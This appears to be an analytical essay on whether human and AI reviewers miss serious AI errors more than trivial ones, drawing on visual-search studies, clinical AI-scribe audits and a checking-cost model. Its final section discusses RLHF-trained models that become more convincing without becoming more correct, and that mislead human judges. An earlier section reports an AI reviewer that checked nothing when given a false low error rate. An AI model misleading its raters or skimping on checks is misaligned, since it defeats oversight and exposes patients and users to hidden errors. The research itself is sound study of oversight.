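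Thirty of the game's 78 kinds of contraband appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap could be because the rare ones were harder to see.

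Players of the game looked for many kinds of target at once, much as a reviewer looks for misspelled names and invented diagnoses in the same document. If people miss a rare kind of target even while finding plenty of common ones, a reviewer who corrects small errors all day could still be bad at spotting rare, severe ones.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) tested this more directly. Participants looked for three kinds of target, and half of all displays contained one, so targets were common overall. One kind made up 70% of the targets, another 20% and the third 10%. People were slowest to find the rarest kind and missed it most often. Medical screening has a similar mix. According to *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, the lesions most likely to be fatal are generally among the less common ones.

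### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up sooner on a display in which they have found nothing. A reviewer of an AI-written contract could likewise read a faulty clause and let it pass, or skim the page and never read the clause.

One of their experiments helps to separate the two. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) reprints the abstract, which reports that when 98% of simulated bags contained a target, the criterion moved the other way and people raised more false alarms. But they didn't say a target was present any faster, even though this was now nearly always the right answer. If people missed rare targets only because they rush through the common answer, they should have sped up here too.

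Eye tracking supports the other cause. Radiologists never look directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Being more suspicious of what they did look at wouldn't have helped them find those cancers.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people's criterion for reporting a target much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Quitting a search early could also look like a stricter criterion in the statistics, because someone who inspects less of a display has fewer chances both to find a target and to raise a false alarm. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, since small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign that studies with weak results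 went unpublished. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably.

Fleck and Mitroff thought many misses had a more trivial cause. After dozens of empty displays, people get used to pressing the "absent" key and may press it just before they register the target. To test this, they let ten of twenty participants reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next trial.

| Displays with a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
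|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group's miss rates were 8%, 19% and 27%, similar to the first group's. Participants had evidently noticed many of the targets they initially missed, and 94.4% of their corrections fixed a miss. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't affect errors when people can correct themselves. But the group had only ten people, and their miss rate after corrections still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, though the difference was not statistically significant.

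In *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009), Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied that the effect persisted in harder searches of simulated baggage even when people could correct their answers. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hout and others in which people still did worse on rare targets, although they could not quit early and slips of the finger were very unlikely. Hasty answers seem to explain much of the effect in fast, easy searches and less of it in difficult ones.

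Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explain radiologists' misses, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while participants in their study averaged under three seconds. A reviewer checking a long AI-written report is more like the radiologists, but one who approves an AI agent's actions one click at a time may be more like the participants. An undo button would help that reviewer only if the agent's action is reversible.

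### Whether higher stakes make up for rarity

Several experiments have tested whether motivation can offset the effect of rarity on detection. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied both how often a target appeared and how many points people won or lost for finding or missing it. People detected a smaller share of targets when targets were rare, as usual, but a larger reward for finding them restored detection. People quickly learned the strategy that earned the most.

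Later results on rewards are less encouraging. In one experiment, Hadjipanayi and colleagues gave seven points for the rarest of three kinds of target and fewer for the common ones. In another, every kind was worth two points. The unequal rewards weakened the effect of rarity but didn't remove it, and a target's frequency mattered more than its value. The comparison was exploratory, and participants had to answer within a second to earn points. Won and Leber and, separately, Clark and Gilchrist also tested rewards, and their results conflict with Navalpakkam's 2009 finding. The simplest explanation may be that Navalpakkam's participants had only one target to keep in mind.

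Earning points in an experiment is a poor substitute for having a patient's life at stake. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) had university volunteers without medical training search mammograms for cancers. Volunteers who first read about the medical importance of the task missed fewer cancers. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people who searched for letters but not those who searched for cancers, perhaps because looking for cancer was already motivating. In another experiment, they falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. Those volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms did not change significantly.

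High stakes can therefore offset some of the effect of rarity, at least when people know beforehand what the important target looks like. Reviewers of AI output often don't know this. A radiologist has seen many tumours, but the person checking an AI-drafted discharge letter may never have seen an AI system invent a diagnosis.

### How far the results carry over to text

The studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled used medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and letters. The letters were shapes to find on a screen, such as a T among Ls, so participants didn't have to read a passage and decide whether it was true. Skimming a text is an obvious counterpart to quitting a search early. The criterion is harder to apply to text, because reviewers have to decide what counts as an error as well as whether one is there.

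Levari and others had people sort items that varied gradually, without telling them whether they were right. When one category became rare, people widened it to include milder cases, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer who looks for misleading claims and gets no feedback might likewise flag more harmless sentences as misleading ones become rare.

Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback after each trial increased the effect of rarity, presumably because each confirmed "absent" answer teaches people that targets are rare. In some experiments on road hazards and blood cells, the effect disappeared without feedback. People who review AI text rarely learn within seconds whether they missed something, so laboratory results may overstate how much rarity affects them. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback either, and participants who couldn't correct themselves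 still missed targets three times as often when targets were rare.

Most of the pooled studies set low prevalence between 2% and 5%, which is a plausible range for errors in fairly good AI drafts. Few went below 1%, though the most serious errors might be that rare. The rarity of errors probably makes people skim AI text, but it is less certain that it makes them more willing to excuse an error they have read.

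### How long a reviewer should check

Skimming isn't always a mistake. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies search theory, which the US Navy developed for finding things at sea, to a worker who checks an AI-written draft. The worker wants to spend as little time as possible overall, including the time that someone later loses to an error that got through. The model uses these quantities:

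- $q$ is the chance that the draft contains an error.
- $V$ is the number of minutes the worker spends checking.
- $\kappa$ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- $R$ is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the worker finds.
- $c$ is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, and is larger than $R$.

The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters and that the chance of not yet having found it shrinks exponentially, to $e^{-V/\kappa}$ after $V$ minutes. The expected cost in minutes is then

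$$V + q\left[(1-e^{-V/\kappa})R + e^{-V/\kappa}c\right]$$

More checking adds to the first term and reduces the chance of paying $c$. The worker should stop when one more minute of checking would save less than a minute later on. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best checking time:

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

The threshold $q^\dagger$ is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile, so $V^*$ is zero there. Above the threshold, substituting $V^*$ into $e^{-V/\kappa}$ gives the probability of missing an error that is present, $q^\dagger/q$. Multiplying this by $q$ gives the share of outputs with a missed error, which is $q^\dagger$ at every error rate above the threshold.

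Lijo's example has $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$, so an escaped error costs ten hours and $q^\dagger$ is about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

| Error rate $q$ | Best checking time | Chance of missing an error that is present | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 200 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 50 | 8.5 |
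| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 10 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 5 | 5 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the worker goes from missing one error in six to missing most of them. This minimises the total cost, but it looks like a severe low-prevalence effect, and an employer who measured only the miss rate would think the reviewers had become careless. A better AI model saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of missed errors until it is good enough that nobody should check it.

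People in the 2005 experiment didn't behave like this worker. When tools became fifty times rarer, the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so people missed far fewer tools in total. Nobody had told them the costs the model assumes, so they had no reason to follow it. The model also leaves out false alarms, so it can represent people ending a search early but not people using a stricter criterion for reporting a tool.

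In the model, the worker should check for longer when the stakes are higher. At an error rate of 1%, raising $c$ from 600 to 6,000 minutes raises the best checking time from 0.8 to 12.4 minutes and lowers the miss rate from 85% to 8%. But the worker can give high-stakes outputs more time only if they can tell which ones those are. Suppose half the outputs have the lower $c$ and half the higher, and they all look the same. The worker should then check each one for about 9.4 minutes, and will miss 15% of the errors in both groups.

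Checking time depends on $q(c-R)$, roughly the error rate times the loss from a missed error. If one error is ten times rarer than another but causes ten times the loss, the two get about the same checking time. For a worker who can tell the outputs apart, severe errors are harder to catch than minor ones only if they are rarer by a larger factor than they are worse.

In the model, a worker catches severe and mild errors at the same rate when both occur in the same kind of draft, because one search is equally likely to find either. But players of Airport Scanner and participants in the three-target experiment missed the rare kinds more often within the same search, which suggests that people look for particular kinds of thing rather than for anything wrong. Rarity can therefore make severe errors harder for people to catch, even where a perfectly calculating worker would catch both kinds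 equally often.

### When the reviewer has the wrong error rate

Workers rarely know the true error rate. If a worker believes the AI system errs $m$ times less often than it does, but still checks a little, the worker misses $m$ times as many errors as with an accurate belief. The total loss from the mistaken belief is $\kappa(m-1-\ln m)$ minutes per draft. With $\kappa = 5$, underestimating the error rate by a factor of ten appears to save about 12 minutes but actually loses 33.5. Overestimating it by the same factor loses only about 7. These figures assume an exponential detection curve, but for any detection curve, too much trust never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors.

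Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. Claude Haiku 5.5 had drafted briefs with nine financial figures about three companies, and some drafts had one wrong figure planted in them. The reviewer could look up the figures in the companies' filings. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

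When its instructions stated the true error rate, the reviewer looked up more figures on average as the rate rose, but it almost always checked either all nine or none. It checked none in three out of four reviews at a 2% error rate, and all nine at rates of 10% and above. The model had predicted a gradual increase.

Lijo then gave the AI reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, and told it that the error rate was 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the reviews and missed nine of the twelve errors. When it was given the true rate for the same drafts, it missed none. Even with the false rate, it corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so it had not become more lenient about what it saw. Warning it to treat the 3% rate as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

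The errors were equally common in both conditions, so believing they were rare was enough to make the reviewer miss them. We don't know whether people would react as strongly, because they aren't usually told how much each mistake counts against them. The experiment also doesn't show how well even this reviewer catches errors that really are rare, because none of the drafts contained an error when the true rate was 2%.

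## Whether serious errors are less visible than trivial ones

Reviewers who don't look anything up can still reject a draft because something in it looks wrong. How well this protects people from the worst errors depends on whether serious errors look wrong more or less often than trivial ones.

### What reviewers go by when they don't verify

A reviewer who doesn't check a claim against a source has to rely on other signs, such as whether the text reads smoothly, sounds confident, cites references, fits what the reviewer expected, or comes from a source the reviewer trusts. These signs take almost no time to read, and they can be useful with human authors, since people who don't know a subject often write about it badly. They are less useful with language models, which write fluent and confident prose whether they are right or wrong.

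In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant. The questions in the last round were meant to mislead, and some were about things that don't exist. When asked about an AI and democracy summit in Brussels that never took place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited real documents on related subjects. In another answer, Gemini correctly pointed out that a UNESCO charter didn't exist, then listed changes UNESCO had supposedly made in that area. None of the evaluators reported this speculation.

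All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and other members of the team decided which errors the evaluators had missed. The study gives useful examples of how people judge AI answers, but it doesn't give a catch rate or grade the errors by harm.

Psychologists have studied the effect of expectation since 1981, when Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", often despite knowing that the man in the story was Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on this "Moses illusion". Erickson and Mattson's participants gave the expected answer to 52.3% of the faulty questions, despite being warned that some might be faulty. Moving the wrong name to the start of a true-or-false statement lowered this to 26.5%. Replacing Moses with Nixon removed the illusion.

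Readers seem to check only whether a word roughly matches what they remember, and Moses is close enough to Noah. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether this Moses illusion would persist if people could always choose "can't say", the right response to a faulty question. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. The students chose "can't say" for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones. Some of them probably didn't know the facts, since a separate group of students knew them only about 70% of the time. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

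A wrong word in an AI draft can also go unnoticed if it belongs to the right category. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In one note, the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine. In another, a diabetes test result of about 7.7% became 7.0%. A reader could easily miss either error. It would be harder to miss the note that named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, when the real name was inaudible.

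An error that is close in meaning to the correct word can do little harm or a lot. Swapping one painkiller for a similar one may be almost harmless because the two drugs do much the same thing. "Left" and "right" are also close in meaning, but a surgeon who reads the wrong one may operate on a healthy knee.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied trust in the source of a mark. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. A checklist showed which of the five parts were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for the rest, which made the 5 too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

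When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. Adjusted for differences between the teachers, this gap was 22% larger with the AI label. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, though they measured teachers' opinions of the grader only after the marking.

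With the AI label, teachers still ended up closer to the fair mark when the 5 was too harsh, and so hurt the student, than when it was too lenient, where they were 1.8 points off. This result therefore doesn't support the conclusion that people correct AI errors less when the errors hurt someone. The checklist also made the error easy to see, so the experiment is better evidence of teachers' reluctance to overrule a mark than of their ability to notice a wrong one.

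### When right and wrong answers look alike

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested whether anything on the surface of an AI answer shows that it is wrong. They audited Apple's small language model, which runs on the user's device and which developers can build into apps. The model gave 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong.

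Researchers compared right and wrong answers from a small Apple model on 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging, specific details and stated confidence. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart using only these features. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For three other small models, the scores were between 0.54 and 0.64. Stated confidence was useless because the Apple model put it at about 99% almost every time.

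Asking the same question five times and comparing the answers worked much better. On questions with a false premise, withholding answers that disagreed cut confident made-up answers from 75% to 3%. But it also meant the system answered only 28% of ordinary factual questions.

Pandey and colleagues caution that only a study with real users could measure how much harm results from wrong answers that carry no visible cue. The lack of a cue meets a necessary condition for users failing to protect themselves, but doesn't establish that they will fail. The audit's 15 features also leave out meaning, which can reveal an error to an informed reader. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will reject "Sydney" however well the sentence reads. The audit also didn't grade wrong answers by severity, so it can't show whether serious errors look more ordinary than trivial ones.

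### Why plausibility alone doesn't produce the correlation

If all AI errors looked equally plausible, reviewers who judged by appearance would miss many of them, but they would miss serious and trivial errors at the same rate.

Let $O$ be how odd an error looks, and suppose that each extra unit of oddness raises the catch probability $D$ by a fixed amount $b$, so that $D = a + bO$. With $H$ for potential harm, as before,

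$$\mathrm{Cov}(H,D) = b\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,O)$$

Since $b$ is positive, the effect of appearance depends on how harm relates to oddness. If more harmful errors look less odd, their appearance makes them harder to catch. If harm and oddness are unrelated, appearance makes no difference, and the hypothesis needs other support, such as the rarity of serious errors. If more harmful errors look odder, the hypothesis holds only if their rarity outweighs their appearance.

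In an invented example, reviewers catch 80% of errors that look odd and 30% of errors that look ordinary. Half of the trivial errors look odd, but only a fifth of the serious ones do, so the reviewers catch 55% of the trivial errors and 40% of the serious ones. If the AI system's writing improves until no error looks odd, as might happen when training rewards convincing answers, both rates fall to 30%. Serious errors are then no harder to catch than trivial ones, but reviewers miss a larger share of both.

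### Four errors in one medical note

For example, a patient might tell a doctor about a chest infection, a penicillin allergy, and a daily 3 mg dose of warfarin to prevent blood clots. An AI scribe might then draft a note with four errors.

| Error | What the draft contains | Harm if nobody corrects it | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "Chest infecton" | None | The word itself |
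| Absurd dose | "Paracetamol 50 g four times a day" | Death, if anyone followed it | Each dose would be about a hundred tablets |
| Plausible wrong dose | "Warfarin 5 mg a day" | Perhaps a serious bleed | Nothing in the draft, since 3 mg and 5 mg are both ordinary doses |
| Missing allergy | No mention of penicillin | Perhaps a fatal reaction to a later prescription | Only the reviewer's memory, or the habit of looking for allergies |

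The wrong warfarin dose and the missing allergy fit the hypothesis that harmful errors are harder to see, but the absurd dose contradicts it. Whether serious errors are harder to catch overall depends on how common each kind is. As an invented example, suppose reviewers catch 70% of misspellings, 95% of absurd doses, 30% of plausible wrong doses and 20% of missing allergies. If plausible wrong doses and missing allergies are equally common, serious errors are easier to catch on average than misspellings only when absurd doses make up more than 64% of the serious errors.

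Misspellings also don't represent trivial errors well, because many trivial errors look ordinary too. When a patient said that a pain "started yesterday", one scribe in the audit by Fox and colleagues wrote that it started on August 9, 2026. The audit recorded 44 findings of this kind, and its review panel rated only two as highly important. Fox and colleagues expect such details to be easy to overlook, but they didn't test this on clinicians.

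Trivial omissions are just as easy to overlook as serious ones. Leaving the patient's holiday plans out of a note is no more noticeable than leaving out an allergy, and may be less so, because doctors know that a note should mention allergies. Knowing this helps them notice a blank allergy line, but it helps much less when the line is filled in incorrectly. For example, an AI scribe in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

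### How many severe errors are omissions

Omissions are still the strongest candidate for errors that are both harmful and hard to see. To catch one, a reviewer has to think of what should have been in the draft, rather than check a statement that is already there.

AI checkers have trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight designs of AI checker on pairs of medical notes, one intact and one with an error. The checkers' success at scoring the faulty note lower ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. People may not have the same trouble with omissions, since physicians in one study with planted errors caught them about as often as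 objective errors.

Whether reviewers notice an omission also depends on what they already know. A doctor checking an AI scribe's note was at the consultation and may remember an allergy that the note omits, but a doctor who asks an AI system for specialist advice may not know about a test that the answer leaves out.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, studied advice of this second kind. They took 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions by how much harm would result from taking them if they were inappropriate, or omitting them if they were appropriate. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The 20 language models and four clinical AI tools tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

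Wu and colleagues warn that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one to a reader who trusts it. They also had physicians work through the same cases with an AI assistant. The physicians often left out good advice the assistant had given but thought of things it had missed, so readers do supply some of what is missing.

The 80% figure depends partly on how the benchmark works. The cases came from patients who needed something done, and doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The automated grader also often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor might have treated as outside their role.

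*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compared seven AI scribes' notes with transcripts of eight acted consultations, and four doctors rated the severity of each error. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors and 60% of the severe ones. But only 5.3% of omissions were severe, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations (invented content) and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies.

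The physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* rated errors in their own notes and produced a similar pattern. Of their 23 ratings of 4 or 5 for severity, seven were for omissions and nine for hallucinations. The shares among severe and milder errors follow from the two studies' figures:

| Study | Omissions among severe errors | Omissions among milder errors |
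|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | 60% | 86% |
| *Quality of Clinical Notes* | 30% | 48% |

In both studies, omissions make up a smaller share of severe errors than of milder ones. If omissions are harder to see, this makes severe errors easier to catch overall, contrary to the hypothesis. For example, if reviewers caught 20% of omissions and 60% of other errors, regardless of severity, they would catch 36% of the severe errors and 26% of the milder ones, given the mix of errors in Draper and colleagues' study.

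A high share of omissions among severe errors supports the hypothesis only if the share among mild errors is lower. The headline result from Wu and colleagues doesn't include the share among mild errors. The physicians' ratings of their own notes are weak evidence too, because they exclude any omissions the physicians overlooked. Draper and colleagues' comparison with transcripts largely avoids this problem, but it covers only eight consultations.

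The result may also depend on what counts as an omission. A good summary leaves things out, so an audit that counts every missing detail as an error will find many mild omissions. In *One note in three*, two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and a third decided when they disagreed. Of 5,898 suspected errors, 618 survived, and 23.1% of those were omissions, compared with 54–86% of errors in other audits. When Fox and colleagues used a lenient instruction instead of a strict one on a sample of the notes, the share of suspected errors that survived rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

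Some of the omissions that passed the strict test were important. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had told the patient, and the panel rated 52 of these 53 findings as highly important. If auditors count only omissions that matter, omissions are severe almost by definition, and severe errors will seem harder to see. Severe errors may seem easier to see if auditors count every lost detail, because mild omissions may then heavily outnumber severe ones.

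Raters also disagree about how much harm an omission could do. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested how AI models answer medical questions where caution could hurt the patient. In one case, a patient has ten days of a sedative left, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asks how to come off the drug safely. An AI evaluator using a detailed protocol found some harm from omission in 551 answers. A second AI evaluator with a simpler rubric found none in 477 (86.6%) of the same answers.

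Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with the second judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the rubric. Under it, an answer that refused the request but pointed to usable help could score at most 1 out of 4 for harm. The measured harm of an omission can therefore depend heavily on the rubric. Gringras designed the questions to tempt models into withholding information, so these figures don't show how often harmful omissions occur in ordinary use.

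The mix of errors also varies between tools. The scribe in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* used both video and sound to record patients' medication. It got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and 36 of these were errors of commission.

### Errors whose size gives them away

Some errors are easy to notice because they are so large. A scribe in the audit by Fox and colleagues recorded a patient's temperature as 13.7°C, which any nurse would doubt. A nurse would have no reason to doubt a recorded temperature of 37.3°C for a patient whose temperature was 39.3°C. Yet this smaller error would conceal a fever. Omissions can also be large enough to notice. A reviewer might overlook one missing symptom but wonder why a note gives advice without any diagnosis.

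With doses, size often goes together with harm, at least up to a point. In this invented example, three kinds of overdose are equally common:

| Dose in the draft | Potential harm | Catch rate | Harm expected after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too high | 1 | 5% | 0.95 |
| Twice the right dose | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| 100 times the right dose | 100 | 99% | 1 |

Larger errors are more harmful, but reviewers also catch them more often, so the hypothesis is false here. Doubled doses, which are large enough to hurt someone and small enough to look normal, still account for about 95% of the harm from errors that reviewers miss. A log of harmed patients would contain hardly any hundredfold overdoses, so it could again give the false impression that the worst errors are the hardest to catch.

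## Whether training on human approval leaves the errors people miss

The errors in an AI system's output depend partly on how developers trained it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. If the raters overlook the same things that later reviewers do, training could remove the errors those reviewers would catch and leave the ones they would miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen in AI-written alignment research.

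### How approval selects errors

Suppose a model drafts several summaries of the same consultation. One gives an absurd dose of paracetamol, and another gives a wrong but ordinary dose of warfarin. A rater marks down the first and approves the second. Training then makes the absurd dose less likely and reinforces the wrong warfarin dose as if it were correct. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

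The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers some evidence that behaviours spread and shrink in this way. In the method it describes, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training pushes it towards each attempt according to that attempt's score relative to the others. The researchers borrowed an equation from population genetics, in which a behaviour's growth depends on how common it already is and how much better it scores than the alternatives. They fitted the equation's one constant to a single training run and compared its predictions with 318 runs. The equation predicted changes in behaviour better than starting frequency alone, and it accurately predicted how far a change in the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

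Training on human approval depends on differences between a model's attempts. If the model makes the same mistake every time, raters mark every attempt down by the same amount, and training has no better attempt to reinforce. So some errors could survive even though raters always catch them.

For the rest, a simple model shows how strong the selection can be. Suppose there are two equally common types of error, with 1 unit of each. Raters catch 80% of the easy type and 20% of the hard type, and each round of training removes whatever they catch. An error type with catch probability $d$ that starts at $w_0$ units then has

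$$w_n = w_0(1-d)^n$$

units left after $n$ rounds.

| Rounds of training | Easy type left | Hard type left | Hard type's share of errors | Overall catch rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% | 32% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 94% | 24% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 98% | 21% | 0.41 |

The reviewers' skill here doesn't change when the model is trained. Their catch rate falls from 50% to 21% because training has already removed most of the errors they were good at finding. They also miss fewer errors in total.

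This selection does not depend on harm. If half the errors of each type are harmful at the start, half of each type are still harmful after three rounds, and reviewers catch 21% of the harmful errors and 21% of the harmless ones. Training would have to treat harmful and harmless errors differently to produce a correlation between harm and detection.

### When raters punish harmful errors more

Raters probably punish harmful errors more heavily than harmless ones. Suppose harmful errors shrink by the equivalent of three rounds of training, and harmless errors by the equivalent of one. Each group starts with 1 unit of errors that are easy to catch and 1 unit that are hard to catch.

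| | Errors left | Catch rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless, before training | 2.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Harmful, after three rounds | 0.52 | 21% | 0.41 |
| Harmless, after one round | 1.0 | 32% | 0.68 |

Harmful errors are now harder to catch than harmless ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the harmful errors that get past reviewers have fallen from 1.0 to 0.41 units, so people are safer. If the developers had punished harmful errors as lightly as harmless ones, there would be no correlation between harm and ease of detection, but more harmful errors would get through, 0.68 units. A negative correlation in a trained model therefore doesn't show that training made the model more dangerous.

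The gap may also be temporary. If both kinds of error go through three times as much training, reviewers catch 20% of the remaining harmful errors and 21% of the remaining harmless ones, because nearly all the errors left are hard to catch.

These numbers are an illustration, and they depend on several assumptions:

- Before training, harm is unrelated to how easily people catch an error.
- The raters and the later reviewers catch the same types of error at the same rates, which never change.
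- Each round removes exactly the share of errors that raters catch, and a heavier penalty has the same effect as more rounds.
- When training removes an error, the model produces correct work in its place.

The last assumption matters most for safety. A model that loses approval for a visible mistake might learn to do the task properly or to make a less visible mistake. Suppose every harmful error that raters catch is replaced by one of the hard type. After three rounds, reviewers miss 1.6 of the 2 units of harmful errors that remain. Their catch rate is 20%, almost the same as the 21% in the table, but they miss nearly four times as many harmful errors as in the table. Under the other assumptions, reviewers miss more harmful errors after three rounds than before training if more than about 57% of caught errors are replaced by hard ones.

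A falling catch rate is therefore ambiguous by itself. Researchers also need to know whether the work got better.

### Models that became more convincing without becoming more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models based on Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder. One chose between two answers to each question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve puzzles. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could consult the story, the students could run the code, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

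People approved the model's outputs more often after training, but the outputs were barely more correct. The catch rates below are for problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Caught before training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
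| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

The students put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain why they caught fewer of the wrong ones. They tended to look first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, a faulty program from the trained model passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the first test a student tried.

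The easily noticed mistakes went away, but other mistakes seem to have replaced them. Before training, when the question-answering model argued for a wrong answer, it sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing.

But the experiment had flaws that probably exaggerated the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the code cut the stories to less than a tenth of their average length during training. GPT-4o judged that around 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the story, so its only basis for rewarding a correct answer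 was how plausible the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, which used general chatbot preferences. They switched to a newer model, gave both models the full story and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model went back to learning little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but the model or prompt must also have mattered.

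They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers would still have misled people. The programming result is less affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the puzzles and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, says its writers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

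In a reply included in the forum version, the original team argue that shortened inputs are common outside the richest laboratories, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long article. The first point may soon be out of date because it depends on budgets. The second is more interesting, because plenty of raters do judge a summary without reading what it summarises. Chandna and colleagues dispute whether this experiment shows much about how strong the incentive to mislead people is in ordinary training on human feedback, though they don't dispute that the incentive exists.

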